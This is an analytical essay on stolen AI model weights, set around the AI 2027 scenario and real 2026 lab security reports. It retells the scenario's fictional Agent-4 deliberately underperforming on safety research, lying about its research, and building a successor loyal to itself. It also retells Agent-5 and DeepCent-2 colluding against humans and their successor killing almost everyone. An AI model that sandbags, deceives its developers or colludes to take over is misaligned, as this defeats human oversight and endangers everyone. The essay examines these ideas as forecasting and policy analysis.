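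After the scenario came out, a reader objected that a single theft was naive, because China had insiders at OpenBrain, already understood how the company built its models, and could also distil them. Dean agreed that China might well have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, and said the choice had been a toss-up. The story has just one theft partly because OpenBrain and the government could make the next one much harder, quickly and at little cost. Dean also argued that China stays only two or three months behind through 2027, so another theft would gain it too little to justify the expense.

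The first of these reasons is more convincing. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. This hardly slows its research, but copying Agent-3, at about ten terabytes, would now take more than three months. An all-out Chinese operation might still get around these limits, but American intelligence is on high alert and expects to detect one in advance.

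Between March and June 2027, OpenBrain's research progress multiplier rises from 4 to 10. A thief who spent those three months copying a model would finish after OpenBrain had done between 12 and 30 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research and built a much better one. The limit on OpenBrain's connections is therefore useful even if theft remains possible, as long as it slows the copying enough that the stolen model is outdated when it arrives.

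The claim that China would gain too little is less convincing, because it relies on the gap in calendar months. DeepCent's two-month lag in August 2027 equals 20 to 50 months of work at an ordinary pace, and a copy of OpenBrain's latest model would eliminate much of it. China's leaders in the story seem to see the value of a copy, since some of them propose trying to steal the weights again that month, perhaps by getting people into a data centre. Others would rather act against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

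Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had commented on a draft of the scenario, thought China would probably have stolen the weights again. He had become less confident in limits on outside connections because companies were moving towards smaller models trained more heavily with reinforcement learning, and because he thought it might be possible to compress models further. Smaller files make a large difference to Dean's arithmetic. If a limit makes a ten-terabyte file take three months to copy, a five-terabyte file takes six or seven weeks and a one-terabyte file takes nine days.

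Greenblatt also thought that a thief might not need the whole file. Companies first train a model on a huge quantity of text, then improve it with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. A rival that could collect enough of the improved model's outputs might get much of the benefit of that second stage by training its own model on them, which is called distillation. After February 2027 China would have a good model to start from, Agent-2. Greenblatt was unsure how much of a model's ability comes from each stage. If most of it comes from the first stage, in a very large model, distillation gives the thief much less.

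He didn't think this completely undermined the forecast. Keeping secrets safe is probably harder than preventing this kind of distillation, so a company that had reached level 5 security for its secrets by December 2027 would have dealt with both. Such a short takeoff also leaves time for only a few operations that take months. By his count, OpenBrain has only three main models before that December, so even two thefts would give China most of them. He still considered a single theft plausible, but less likely than repeated thefts.

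Later events support part of Greenblatt's argument. The September 2026 advisory that accused DeepSeek of distillation covered six Chinese companies and Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). But American companies sell those models to the public, while OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself. China would need an insider to collect their outputs, or would have to distill Agent-3-mini, the weaker version that OpenBrain releases in July 2027. The accusations are good evidence that companies find distillation worthwhile, but much weaker evidence that it would work on a model that outsiders can't use.

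A second theft seems more likely than it looks in the story. China is limited to one theft only if the Americans detect it quickly, the next model stays large, and most of that model's value lies in something China can't get from its outputs. OpenBrain can influence the first condition, but the other two depend on how AI develops.

### Security at the real companies in late 2026

Dean expected the leading American company to be protecting its weights at level 3 in December 2026, which was about right or slightly optimistic. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that, according to two people familiar with the matter, both companies were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic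 Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same report and puts both below level 3. The difference matters little for theft by a state, since level 3 is not meant to stop states, and OpenBrain was at level 3 when China stole its weights.

Secrets look less safe, as Dean also expected. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that a cybersecurity startup called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. The hacking was friendly, and Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, places such a break-in within a bug-hunting programme. Harjas argues that if a startup can get in within hours, a state could easily steal the company's secrets. That seems fair for secrets, which Dean put at level 2 for this date. The break-in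 is weaker evidence about the weights, because a company can lock those down much more tightly than its employees' accounts.

Anthropic has tied its plans to security, at least in part. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in late November the company put off its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The protections are partly meant to stop people from using the model for unauthorised hacking. Delaying the release helps with that, but it does nothing by itself to prevent theft, because the finished model is still on the company's servers, as Agent-2 is in *AI 2027* when China steals it while OpenBrain is withholding it.

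### The work towards level 5

Most of the effort to reach level 5 has so far gone into designs and standards. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, interviewed or consulted 21 security experts for its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* and found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Since then, several groups have started to write one. The most ambitious is the Security Level 5 Task Force, which has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from the AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

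Its standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), sets out 43 controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years in advance. This helps explain why most of the Berkeley workshop's participants didn't believe in a six-month crash programme. Even a government that could spend $100 billion quickly would take longer to replace a data centre that wasn't designed to resist spying.

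The task force's co-leader, Thiergart (2025), said in *Security* in May 2025 that the aim was to give American companies the option of level 5 within three years. A company with that option could still decide that level 5 costs too much.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower design, a level 5 data centre that only runs finished models and has hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Such a site does less than a research data centre, so it should be easier to seal off. It would suit a company that trains a model, locks it away and sells access to it. In a takeoff, though, the model most worth stealing is the hardest to lock away, because it is still being trained and used for research. OpenBrain never really finishes training Agent-2, and thousands of copies help its researchers every day.

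The American government is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets many of the country's technical standards, published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft threat analysis with basic recommendations. For a workshop that month, it scheduled talks on the task force's level 5 standard and on a RAND standard for level 3 (NIST, 2026). So experts were still discussing the details of level 3, which the leading companies had only just reached, or not quite reached. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as a matter of national security and stop leaving it to them as a business decision. Most participants in Dean's first poll had likewise thought that companies wouldn't reach level 5 without the government.

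### A shorter wait for the model worth stealing

The *AI 2027* team has changed its mind several times about when such a model will arrive. When the scenario came out, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but its members' median estimates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

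In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

The biggest change came in November, when METR, which measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, one so useful that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it,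 at some point in 2027 unless the companies deliberately slow down.

On this measure, Anthropic in November 2026 was at the level OpenBrain reaches in about April 2027, two months after Agent-2 is stolen, and its weights were no safer than OpenBrain's had been. The comparison is rough, since METR's range is wide and progress was behind the scenario on other measures. But it suggests that models worth stealing may already exist, well before anyone has built the security to protect them.

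A real model could be exposed to theft for longer than the one in the story. OpenBrain has its superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and reaches level 5 security for its weights in December, about four months later. If a real company builds such a researcher in 2027 but reaches level 5 in 2028 or 2029, the exposure could last a year or more. Lifland and colleagues now say that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a model and "maybe even the model weights". They are less sure about the weights, which fits Dean's view that secrets are harder to protect than weights.

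They want the companies to pause or slow frontier development, ideally together and then under an international agreement. Their main worry is that nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Unlike a delayed release, a pause before training would also leave no new weights to steal. It would protect the recipe less well, since much of that is already in the company's code and its employees' heads.

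## AI 2027: what the stolen model is worth in the ten months that follow

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has a copy of the best American model and many of the secrets behind it at the end of February 2027. By December, OpenBrain is doing research five times as fast as DeepCent. The theft still matters a great deal, because it brings DeepCent close enough that OpenBrain's leaders think it's too risky to stop, even when their own AI seems to be working against them.

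### Half the speed

DeepCent first has to get Agent-2 running on its mixture of chips. The chips are hard to connect efficiently, and the non-Nvidia ones can't use CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI code depends on. DeepCent's training code is therefore more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. *AI 2027* treats these problems as mostly a matter of hard work and testing, which Agent-2 does well. Within about a month, DeepCent is using its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs.

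The stolen model therefore shortens the time DeepCent needs to adapt it. This is plausible for debugging and tuning, but DeepCent has to get Agent-2 running reasonably well before the model can help, and the scenario doesn't describe that step.

By August, DeepCent has tested Agent-2, put it to work and trained it further. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, down from six before the theft. But it is progressing at only about half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". DeepCent has about 10% of the world's AI compute, and OpenBrain has 20%.

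The AI researcher Sholto Douglas, quoted in Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, guessed that Google's Gemini programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, halving a company's compute cuts its speed to about 62% of what it was. On this rough estimate, the shortage of chips would explain most of DeepCent's slowness, and its weaker model would explain the rest.

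### The gap shrinks, then grows

Dean's security forecast gives research progress multipliers for OpenBrain and DeepCent at several dates, in the version of the story where OpenBrain never slows down. Dividing DeepCent's multiplier by OpenBrain's gives DeepCent's relative pace.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's relative pace | Slowdown of DeepCent from American sabotage |
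|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 2% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 3% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 40% |

DeepCent had been losing ground before the theft. On the same forecast, its pace fell from 97% of OpenBrain's in December 2024 to 88% a year later. The stolen model reverses the decline for only a few months. After April, OpenBrain has better models and more chips, and each improvement in its models speeds up the next. Sabotage also slows DeepCent, but it isn't the main cause. If neither country sabotaged the other, DeepCent would still fall to about a third of OpenBrain's pace by December.

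These percentages may flatter DeepCent, because a company with half the chips would probably be slower even without AI.

The multipliers also give a rough estimate of the capability gap. In December 2026, DeepCent is six months behind and OpenBrain's multiplier has averaged about 1.75 over those months, so the gap is about 10 months of research at ordinary human pace. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind and OpenBrain's multiplier has averaged about 17, so the gap is about 35 months, more than three times as much. The estimate covers only algorithmic progress, not what each company gains from adding chips.

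The gap is smallest in the spring. DeepCent's multiplier in April is the same as OpenBrain's was in March, which suggests that DeepCent is about one month behind, a gap of four or five months of research. If both multipliers then rise at a steady percentage rate until August, the gap returns to about 10 months of research in June, four months after the theft, which is as large as it was in December.

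Without the theft, DeepCent would be much further behind. Suppose it had stayed six months behind OpenBrain, which would have been hard with fewer chips. In August it would have been where OpenBrain was in February, with a multiplier of about 3 instead of 10, and the gap would have been about 55 months of research. On these numbers, the theft and the secrets DeepCent obtained afterwards save it at least 20 months of ordinary research by August.

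If OpenBrain keeps going, DeepCent is three months behind by November. OpenBrain's research multiplier passes 50 in September and 70 in October, so those three months equal more than 150 months of ordinary research. The conversion is less meaningful by then, because OpenBrain is making a year of algorithmic progress every week and will soon reach the limits of Agent-4's design.

### Weights, secrets and pooled chips

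At about the same time, China gets Agent-2's weights, a continuing supply of secrets, and a single national project with most of the country's AI chips. *AI 2027* doesn't say how much of DeepCent's progress comes from each, but its numbers provide some evidence.

The stolen weights probably account for most of the rise in DeepCent's multiplier from 1.5 in February to 4 in April, since its own models could hardly have raised it so quickly. But they can't account for all of it, because Agent-2 gave OpenBrain a multiplier of only 3 in January. To reach 4 with fewer chips, DeepCent must have improved the model or found better ways to use it.

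Secrets become more important later. In March, OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs that lead to Agent-3. One lets a model reason in its own internal numbers instead of in written text. The other repeatedly trains a model to do quickly what it could previously do only by thinking for a long time. A spy can describe both ideas without copying a large file. China learns Agent-3's capabilities and design, and OpenBrain's plans for Agent-4, before losing its last spy in August. DeepCent's multiplier that month is 10, the same as OpenBrain's with Agent-3 in June, although China never gets Agent-3's weights.

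DeepCent might have reached a multiplier of 10 without the secrets its spies supplied. Dean's multipliers imply that it does about 30 months of ordinary research between February and August, while OpenBrain needed only about 22 to get from Agent-2 to that multiplier. If a month of ordinary research at DeepCent is worth at least 70% as much as one at OpenBrain, DeepCent could have made the necessary discoveries by itself. With half the chips, it may well fall short of that, and then the secrets would make up the difference.

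DeepCent's relative pace halves between August and December. Losing the last spy should slow it down, but the United States also tightens its chip restrictions and steps up its sabotage in those months, so the drop doesn't show how much the secrets had helped.

China starts pooling its chips in mid-2026, well before the theft, and this may matter most. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that China's AGI projects together used about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. According to the AI Futures Project, DeepSeek alone had barely 1%. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 only because the government has merged the country's AI companies and sends it nearly all new chips. Its main site grows from the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips in February to five million in August.

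Without pooling, a Chinese company with 1% of the world's compute would have had a twentieth as much as OpenBrain. By Douglas's rule of thumb, it would have moved at about 12% of OpenBrain's pace even with an identical model. The theft gives DeepCent a good model, but DeepCent needs the pooled compute to do much research with it.

### Two months as a reason not to stop

In September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. There are also signs that Agent-4 can't be trusted. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the model had been deliberately doing that work badly. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires.

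The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. They fear that China will take the lead if OpenBrain pauses alone.

In October, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a committee with the company to oversee it. People who want to continue make the same argument to the committee, that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government could cripple the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The story's two endings diverge at the committee's vote.

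This argument assumes that OpenBrain can pause for only as long as DeepCent's lag. But DeepCent may take longer than OpenBrain did to make the same progress. At half OpenBrain's pace, it would need about four months to make up a two-month lag.

Dean's figures for December support the opposite conclusion, but they seem to overstate DeepCent's progress. In them, DeepCent's multiplier rises twentyfold in four months, from 10 in August to 200. OpenBrain's rose only sevenfold in the four months after it reached 10, from June to October, even though OpenBrain had twice the chips and faced no serious sabotage. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, DeepCent's multiplier is only 150 as late as February 2028. If 200 is too high, OpenBrain could safely have paused for longer than the committee believed.

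### The ending where OpenBrain races on

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that hide the problem without solving it. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

By November the lead has grown to three months. China's leader fears both what the United States could do with such an AI and what the AI might do by itself, so he offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. The lead, which was too short to allow a pause in October when it was two months, is now a reason not to pause, and neither the company nor the government ever says how long a lead would be enough.

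DeepCent's next model, DeepCent-2, is mildly superhuman by early 2028. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals aren't the ones its developers intended. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to help each other against the humans. Each convinces its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments let AI take over more of their armed forces and factories.

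In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both nations but serves the two AIs instead. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone, and having a strong AI of its own doesn't protect China.

### The ending where OpenBrain slows down

In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside safety researchers, catches Agent-4 lying about its research and shuts it down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English so that people can follow its thoughts. To build it, OpenBrain goes back to the same basic training as Agent-2, the model China stole.

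OpenBrain loses its lead because of the rebuilding. Safer-1's multiplier barely reaches 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of about the same ability. In January, OpenBrain's next model, Safer-2, roughly matches what Agent-4 could do in October. The rebuilding has set OpenBrain back about three months, one month more than its original lead.

OpenBrain regains its lead by acquiring more chips. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. According to *AI 2027*, brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, but by then AIs are doing all the research in both countries. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier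 is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

DeepCent keeps up surprisingly well. In August, it had half of OpenBrain's chips and 40% of OpenBrain's multiplier. In February, it has a fifth of the chips and American sabotage is cutting its progress by 40%, yet it has 75% of OpenBrain's multiplier. OpenBrain's safety work may explain part of this, since its new approach to training might use as much as 40% of its compute for alignment, up from 1%. Still, chips seem to matter less in the scenario here than they did in August.

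China suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. DeepCent has even fewer people with the right expertise than OpenBrain had in August, and it settles for a safety method that seems likely to work but fails. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to OpenBrain's Safer-4 in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4, which is loyal to the Americans, accepts and tells the White House. Two years later, the Chinese government falls to protests and a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned.

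China therefore loses in both endings, partly because it caught up in capability but not in safety. The theft did not give it people who know how to tell whether the stolen model's successors are trustworthy.

### If the theft had failed

*AI 2027* doesn't include a version in which China fails to steal Agent-2. Its dates suggest that a failed theft would change the second ending more than the first.

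With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have spent three months rebuilding and still been ahead. In December 2027, DeepCent would at best have been where OpenBrain was in June, with a multiplier of 10 against Safer-1's 20. OpenBrain wouldn't have needed its American competitors' chips to stay ahead, so the President would have had less reason to merge the companies and concentrate so much power in one committee. DeepCent-2, if it existed at all by July 2028, would have had less to bargain with. The outcome for the United States would still have depended on whether the safety research worked.

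In the first ending, a longer lead might have changed the vote. It would have made the best argument for continuing much weaker, and only two of the six members who wanted to continue would have had to switch sides for the committee to slow down. But the conversation with the President in November suggests that some of them would have found another reason to continue. If OpenBrain had continued, Agent-5 would have been just as misaligned, and people would probably still have lost control. The main difference is that Agent-5 might not have had to share power with a Chinese AI.

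A failed theft could also have made some things worse. In August, when DeepCent is two months behind, China's hawks already want to act against Taiwan, and a longer lag would have strengthened their case. If OpenBrain had noticed the attempt, the government would probably have tightened the company's security much as it does in the story. If OpenBrain hadn't noticed, or if China had never tried, Agent-3 and Agent-4 would have been less well protected.

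The Inference Magazine reviewer doubts that leaders would behave as they do in either ending. In the first, the committee is jubilant at the chance of a decisive victory over China. The reviewer calls this extremely unrealistic, because great powers have good reason to fear anything that undermines nuclear deterrence, even when it favours them. Leaders with that fear might agree to limits and to ways of checking on each other, whichever of them was ahead. If they did, a two-month lead would matter much less.

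### Are the multipliers too high?

The claim that the theft leaves DeepCent with more research to catch up on depends on OpenBrain's multiplier rising quickly. *AI 2027* puts the multiplier at 4 or 5 once OpenBrain has AI that codes better than the best human engineers, but the same reviewer estimates it at between 1.2 and 3.

The disagreement is about experiments, which Aschenbrenner also saw as the main bottleneck. The reviewer had heard that companies try a change at 10 or 12 sizes before using it in a major training run. The tests can take days or weeks and need many chips. In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 and has about five million chips for experiments, or 25 per copy. The reviewer would rather have a sixth as many automated coders and a million more chips for experiments.

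If the reviewer is right, a stolen model speeds up research less and so is worth less. Chips are worth more, which is bad for a thief with few of them. But the thief would also fall behind more slowly. If OpenBrain's multiplier never went above 3, DeepCent's two-month lag in August would equal at most six months of ordinary research, compared with 10 before the theft. The theft would then have narrowed the gap both in calendar time and in ordinary research. The reviewer therefore doubts that a very small lead before the takeoff would become a very large one.

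The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has moved some way towards this view. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced its earlier forecasting model that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it has smaller speed-ups before that point. The project's more recent estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic supports multipliers of the size OpenBrain has before the theft, but it is little evidence about the multipliers of 25 or 1,000 that leave DeepCent so far behind.

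The later numbers were always tentative. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a median of about a year between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence, with wide error margins, whereas that step takes nine months in the story. According to an appendix to the scenario, progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

### Are the shares of compute right?

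The other assumption behind DeepCent's half speed is that it has half as many chips as OpenBrain. A forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, argues that the compute forecast's section on production basically ignores China, and that Huawei's large new systems could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years, leaving cost aside. The scenario does count Chinese chips, though, and Huawei's processors make up slightly more than half of the computing power China adds in the year to mid-2026. Better Huawei systems would raise China's share, but it isn't clear that they would by 2027.

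In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project defends the ratio by comparing single projects instead of whole countries. It puts China's share of the world's compute at about 15%, with 10 points of that in one national effort, and the leading American company's share at 15–20%. It calls the resulting American advantage modest and accepts that China could catch up, or even lead, if it concentrated its chips better than the United States did.

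The scenario's figure for China's total compute looks about right so far. A separate *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe, finds a Chinese share of 11% in 2026 plausible because the research group Epoch AI recently estimated 11.5%.

The American leader may have less of the world's compute than the scenario assumes. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under four million of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, an average of about 8% each. If one of them still had only 10% in 2027, and China pooled as much as it does in the story, DeepCent would have as many chips as OpenBrain. A stolen model might then end the American lead, as Aschenbrenner feared.

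But there is little sign that China is pooling its chips in this way. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). In the scenario, DeepCent's main site has enough power for the world's largest cluster by mid-2026, but not yet enough chips to fill it. Huawei's real data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A Chinese company that stole a leading model would therefore have far fewer chips than DeepCent, and would probably fall behind again much sooner.

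## Two strategy papers of 2025: secure the weights first, or rely on sabotage

Two strategy papers from the spring of 2025 assume, as *AI 2027* does, that China could steal the best American models if it tried, but they give American leaders opposite advice. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue that the United States should secure its AI companies before it builds more powerful AI, since China would otherwise get the results too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that keeping a superpower out is unrealistic and that trying would do harm. They expect the threat of sabotage to stop either country from getting far enough ahead to dominate the other.

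### "No lead for us to lose"

Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI and security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers, former special forces operators and data-centre builders. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and write that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the companies are secure.

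They argue that if a rival steals a model's weights, the leader's advantage in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, drops to zero. The advantage can even become negative, because the thief can add its own discoveries and still has its whole budget to spend on improving the model.

American law adds to the problem because American intelligence agencies can't freely spy on American companies, but China's can. A breakthrough at OpenAI might therefore strengthen China's armed forces before it strengthens America's. Harris and Harris describe a possible outcome in which an American company gets close to superintelligence, China copies what it needs and quietly sabotages the company, and Chinese companies finish the work. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former officers of the National Security Agency, thought this the most likely outcome. The sabotage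 matters because a thief that only copied the model would still have to outpace a company with more chips.

Harris and Harris weaken the claim with two qualifications. Code and training methods may matter as much as weights until AI does most of the research. The United States could also stay ahead after a theft if it had more chips to run the model on, since current models do better when they can think for longer. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, suggests that a thief short of chips might distill the stolen model into smaller ones that need less computing power. But the original owner can do that as well, and with more chips it could still run more copies than the thief.

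### How good is the evidence?

Harris and Harris are most convincing on how easily a state could do damage. In November 2024 they visited a large AI data centre with former special forces operators. One operator thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security estimated that repairs at the $2 billion facility would take at least six months. Protecting against this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

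Other weaknesses would take years to fix. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep working when the server is off. These chips have privileged access to the server, so whoever compromises them could gain extensive access to it. Many electrical components come from China, which could delay replacements after an attack.

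An attack that destroys a data centre can also lead to theft. If a secure site is destroyed during a race, its owner has to either stop or move the work somewhere less secure.

The evidence that China has already stolen weights is much weaker. In an earlier investigation, company insiders told the authors that states were regularly stealing leading models. A former defence official later told them that China had almost certainly penetrated all the companies severely. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws, unfixed for months, that together would have let someone reach the company's best model and copy it out unnoticed. The flaws show only that a theft was possible. All these sources are anonymous, and the published version blacks out many details, so outsiders can't check much of this evidence.

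Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, adds two incidents that the authors had heard about. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers targeted a component whose loss would have shut a site for months. OpenAI responded that the claims about its security "appear outdated". Greg Allen, of the think tank CSIS, supported the general concern, noting that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. Allen's comparison is a good reason to think China could break in, but it isn't evidence that China has done so.

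War on the Rocks (2025) also argues that the companies are insecure, but it relies on the same evidence, the brothers' "extraordinary inside access." Besides the Google employee whom Aschenbrenner mentioned, The Cipher Brief's article gives one publicly known case at an AI developer, a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of its AI's design. Both cases involved secrets rather than the weights of a leading model.

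Some evidence also suggests that the United States does have a lead. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a House committee, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If China knew every secret and regularly took the weights, the gap would probably be smaller. China may be keeping stolen models hidden instead of releasing them, or it may lack the chips to use everything it steals. Harris and Harris themselves cite the head of DeepSeek, who considered American chip controls the main limit on Chinese progress. But if a shortage of chips is holding China back, America has a lead that theft alone doesn't remove. The "no lead" claim is more plausible as a warning that the lead could disappear just when it matters most.

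### Security before speed

Aschenbrenner had already called for the government to help secure AI research. Harris and Harris neither support nor oppose a national superintelligence project, but they say one would have to slow China's programme and secure American research against theft before pushing towards superintelligence. They argue that without this security, faster American progress would help China at least as much as it helped the United States.

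They think the project would need a new data centre. Several teams were studying whether an existing one could be retrofitted to the necessary standard, and their preliminary conclusion was that it couldn't. IAPS takes the more moderate view that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only way. The project would also need trusted suppliers, constant monitoring of its staff and an intelligence team that disrupted its rivals. The operators they interviewed didn't believe that defences alone could protect any site.

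The obvious objection is that these measures would make the United States lose its lead before they could protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these researchers would send their skills abroad.

Harris and Harris acknowledge a trade-off. They propose faster and more thorough background checks, wider use of a programme that helps national laboratories hire foreigners, and software that makes secure work less cumbersome. They also expect many of the best researchers to put up with isolation and surveillance, because these people see the work as a calling and wouldn't want to be left out.

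These proposals might solve the staffing problem, but not the problem of time. An expert cited in the paper said that the next generation of models could already need level 4 security on RAND's scale, and that reaching it would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". About 20 months later, the leading companies were still at or below level 3, and level 5 would take even longer to reach than level 4.

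A country that insisted on security first might therefore have to pause. But Harris and Harris also say that falling behind because of burdensome security is as bad as falling behind because of theft. They hope to gain time by slowing China down, so their plan depends on sabotage too.

### Why a superpower should be able to spy

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. A state that saw a rival getting close would therefore try to disable the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They most want to deter fully automated AI research.

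"Superintelligence Strategy" assumes that superpowers will spy on each other. It says that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. It also ranks hostile acts by severity. Spying on employees' messages and devices is the mildest. Stealing model weights is one step up, alongside covert attacks on training runs, and below open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres.

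Hendrycks and colleagues argue that spying even helps to keep the peace, since a state that can see how far its rival has progressed is less likely to attack by mistake. They warn that trying to secure a project against a superpower would raise the risk of escalation, take years and probably fail.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If that's right, very secure weights could be dangerous for the country that owns them.

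### Keeping the weights from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues still want AI companies to improve their security, mainly against thieves other than states. The companies should be able to stop well-funded terrorist groups, and employees who might publish a model because they believe AI should be free to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats to deter states but consider terrorists too unpredictable to deter, so they see keeping dangerous models away from terrorists as the only option.

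The paper argues that publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than losing it to China. Nobody can take back a published model, and terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use it to make a biological weapon, which China has the same interest in preventing. The paper therefore considers it better for several responsible states to hold such models than for only one state, or everyone, to hold them.

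They also suggest an easy way to make stolen weights less attractive. A company could announce that it had hidden backdoors in its models, whether or not that was true, and a thief would have to wonder whether the models were safe to use.

Security against terrorists may not be much easier than security against states. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or back terrorist groups, so stopping these groups takes many of the measures in levels 4 and 5. If so, the level of security that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend is either too weak for its purpose or much more expensive than it looks.

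Theft by a superpower could also help terrorists obtain a model. Each government that steals the model becomes another possible source of leaks, and the original owner cannot control how well the thief guards it.

### What a theft changes

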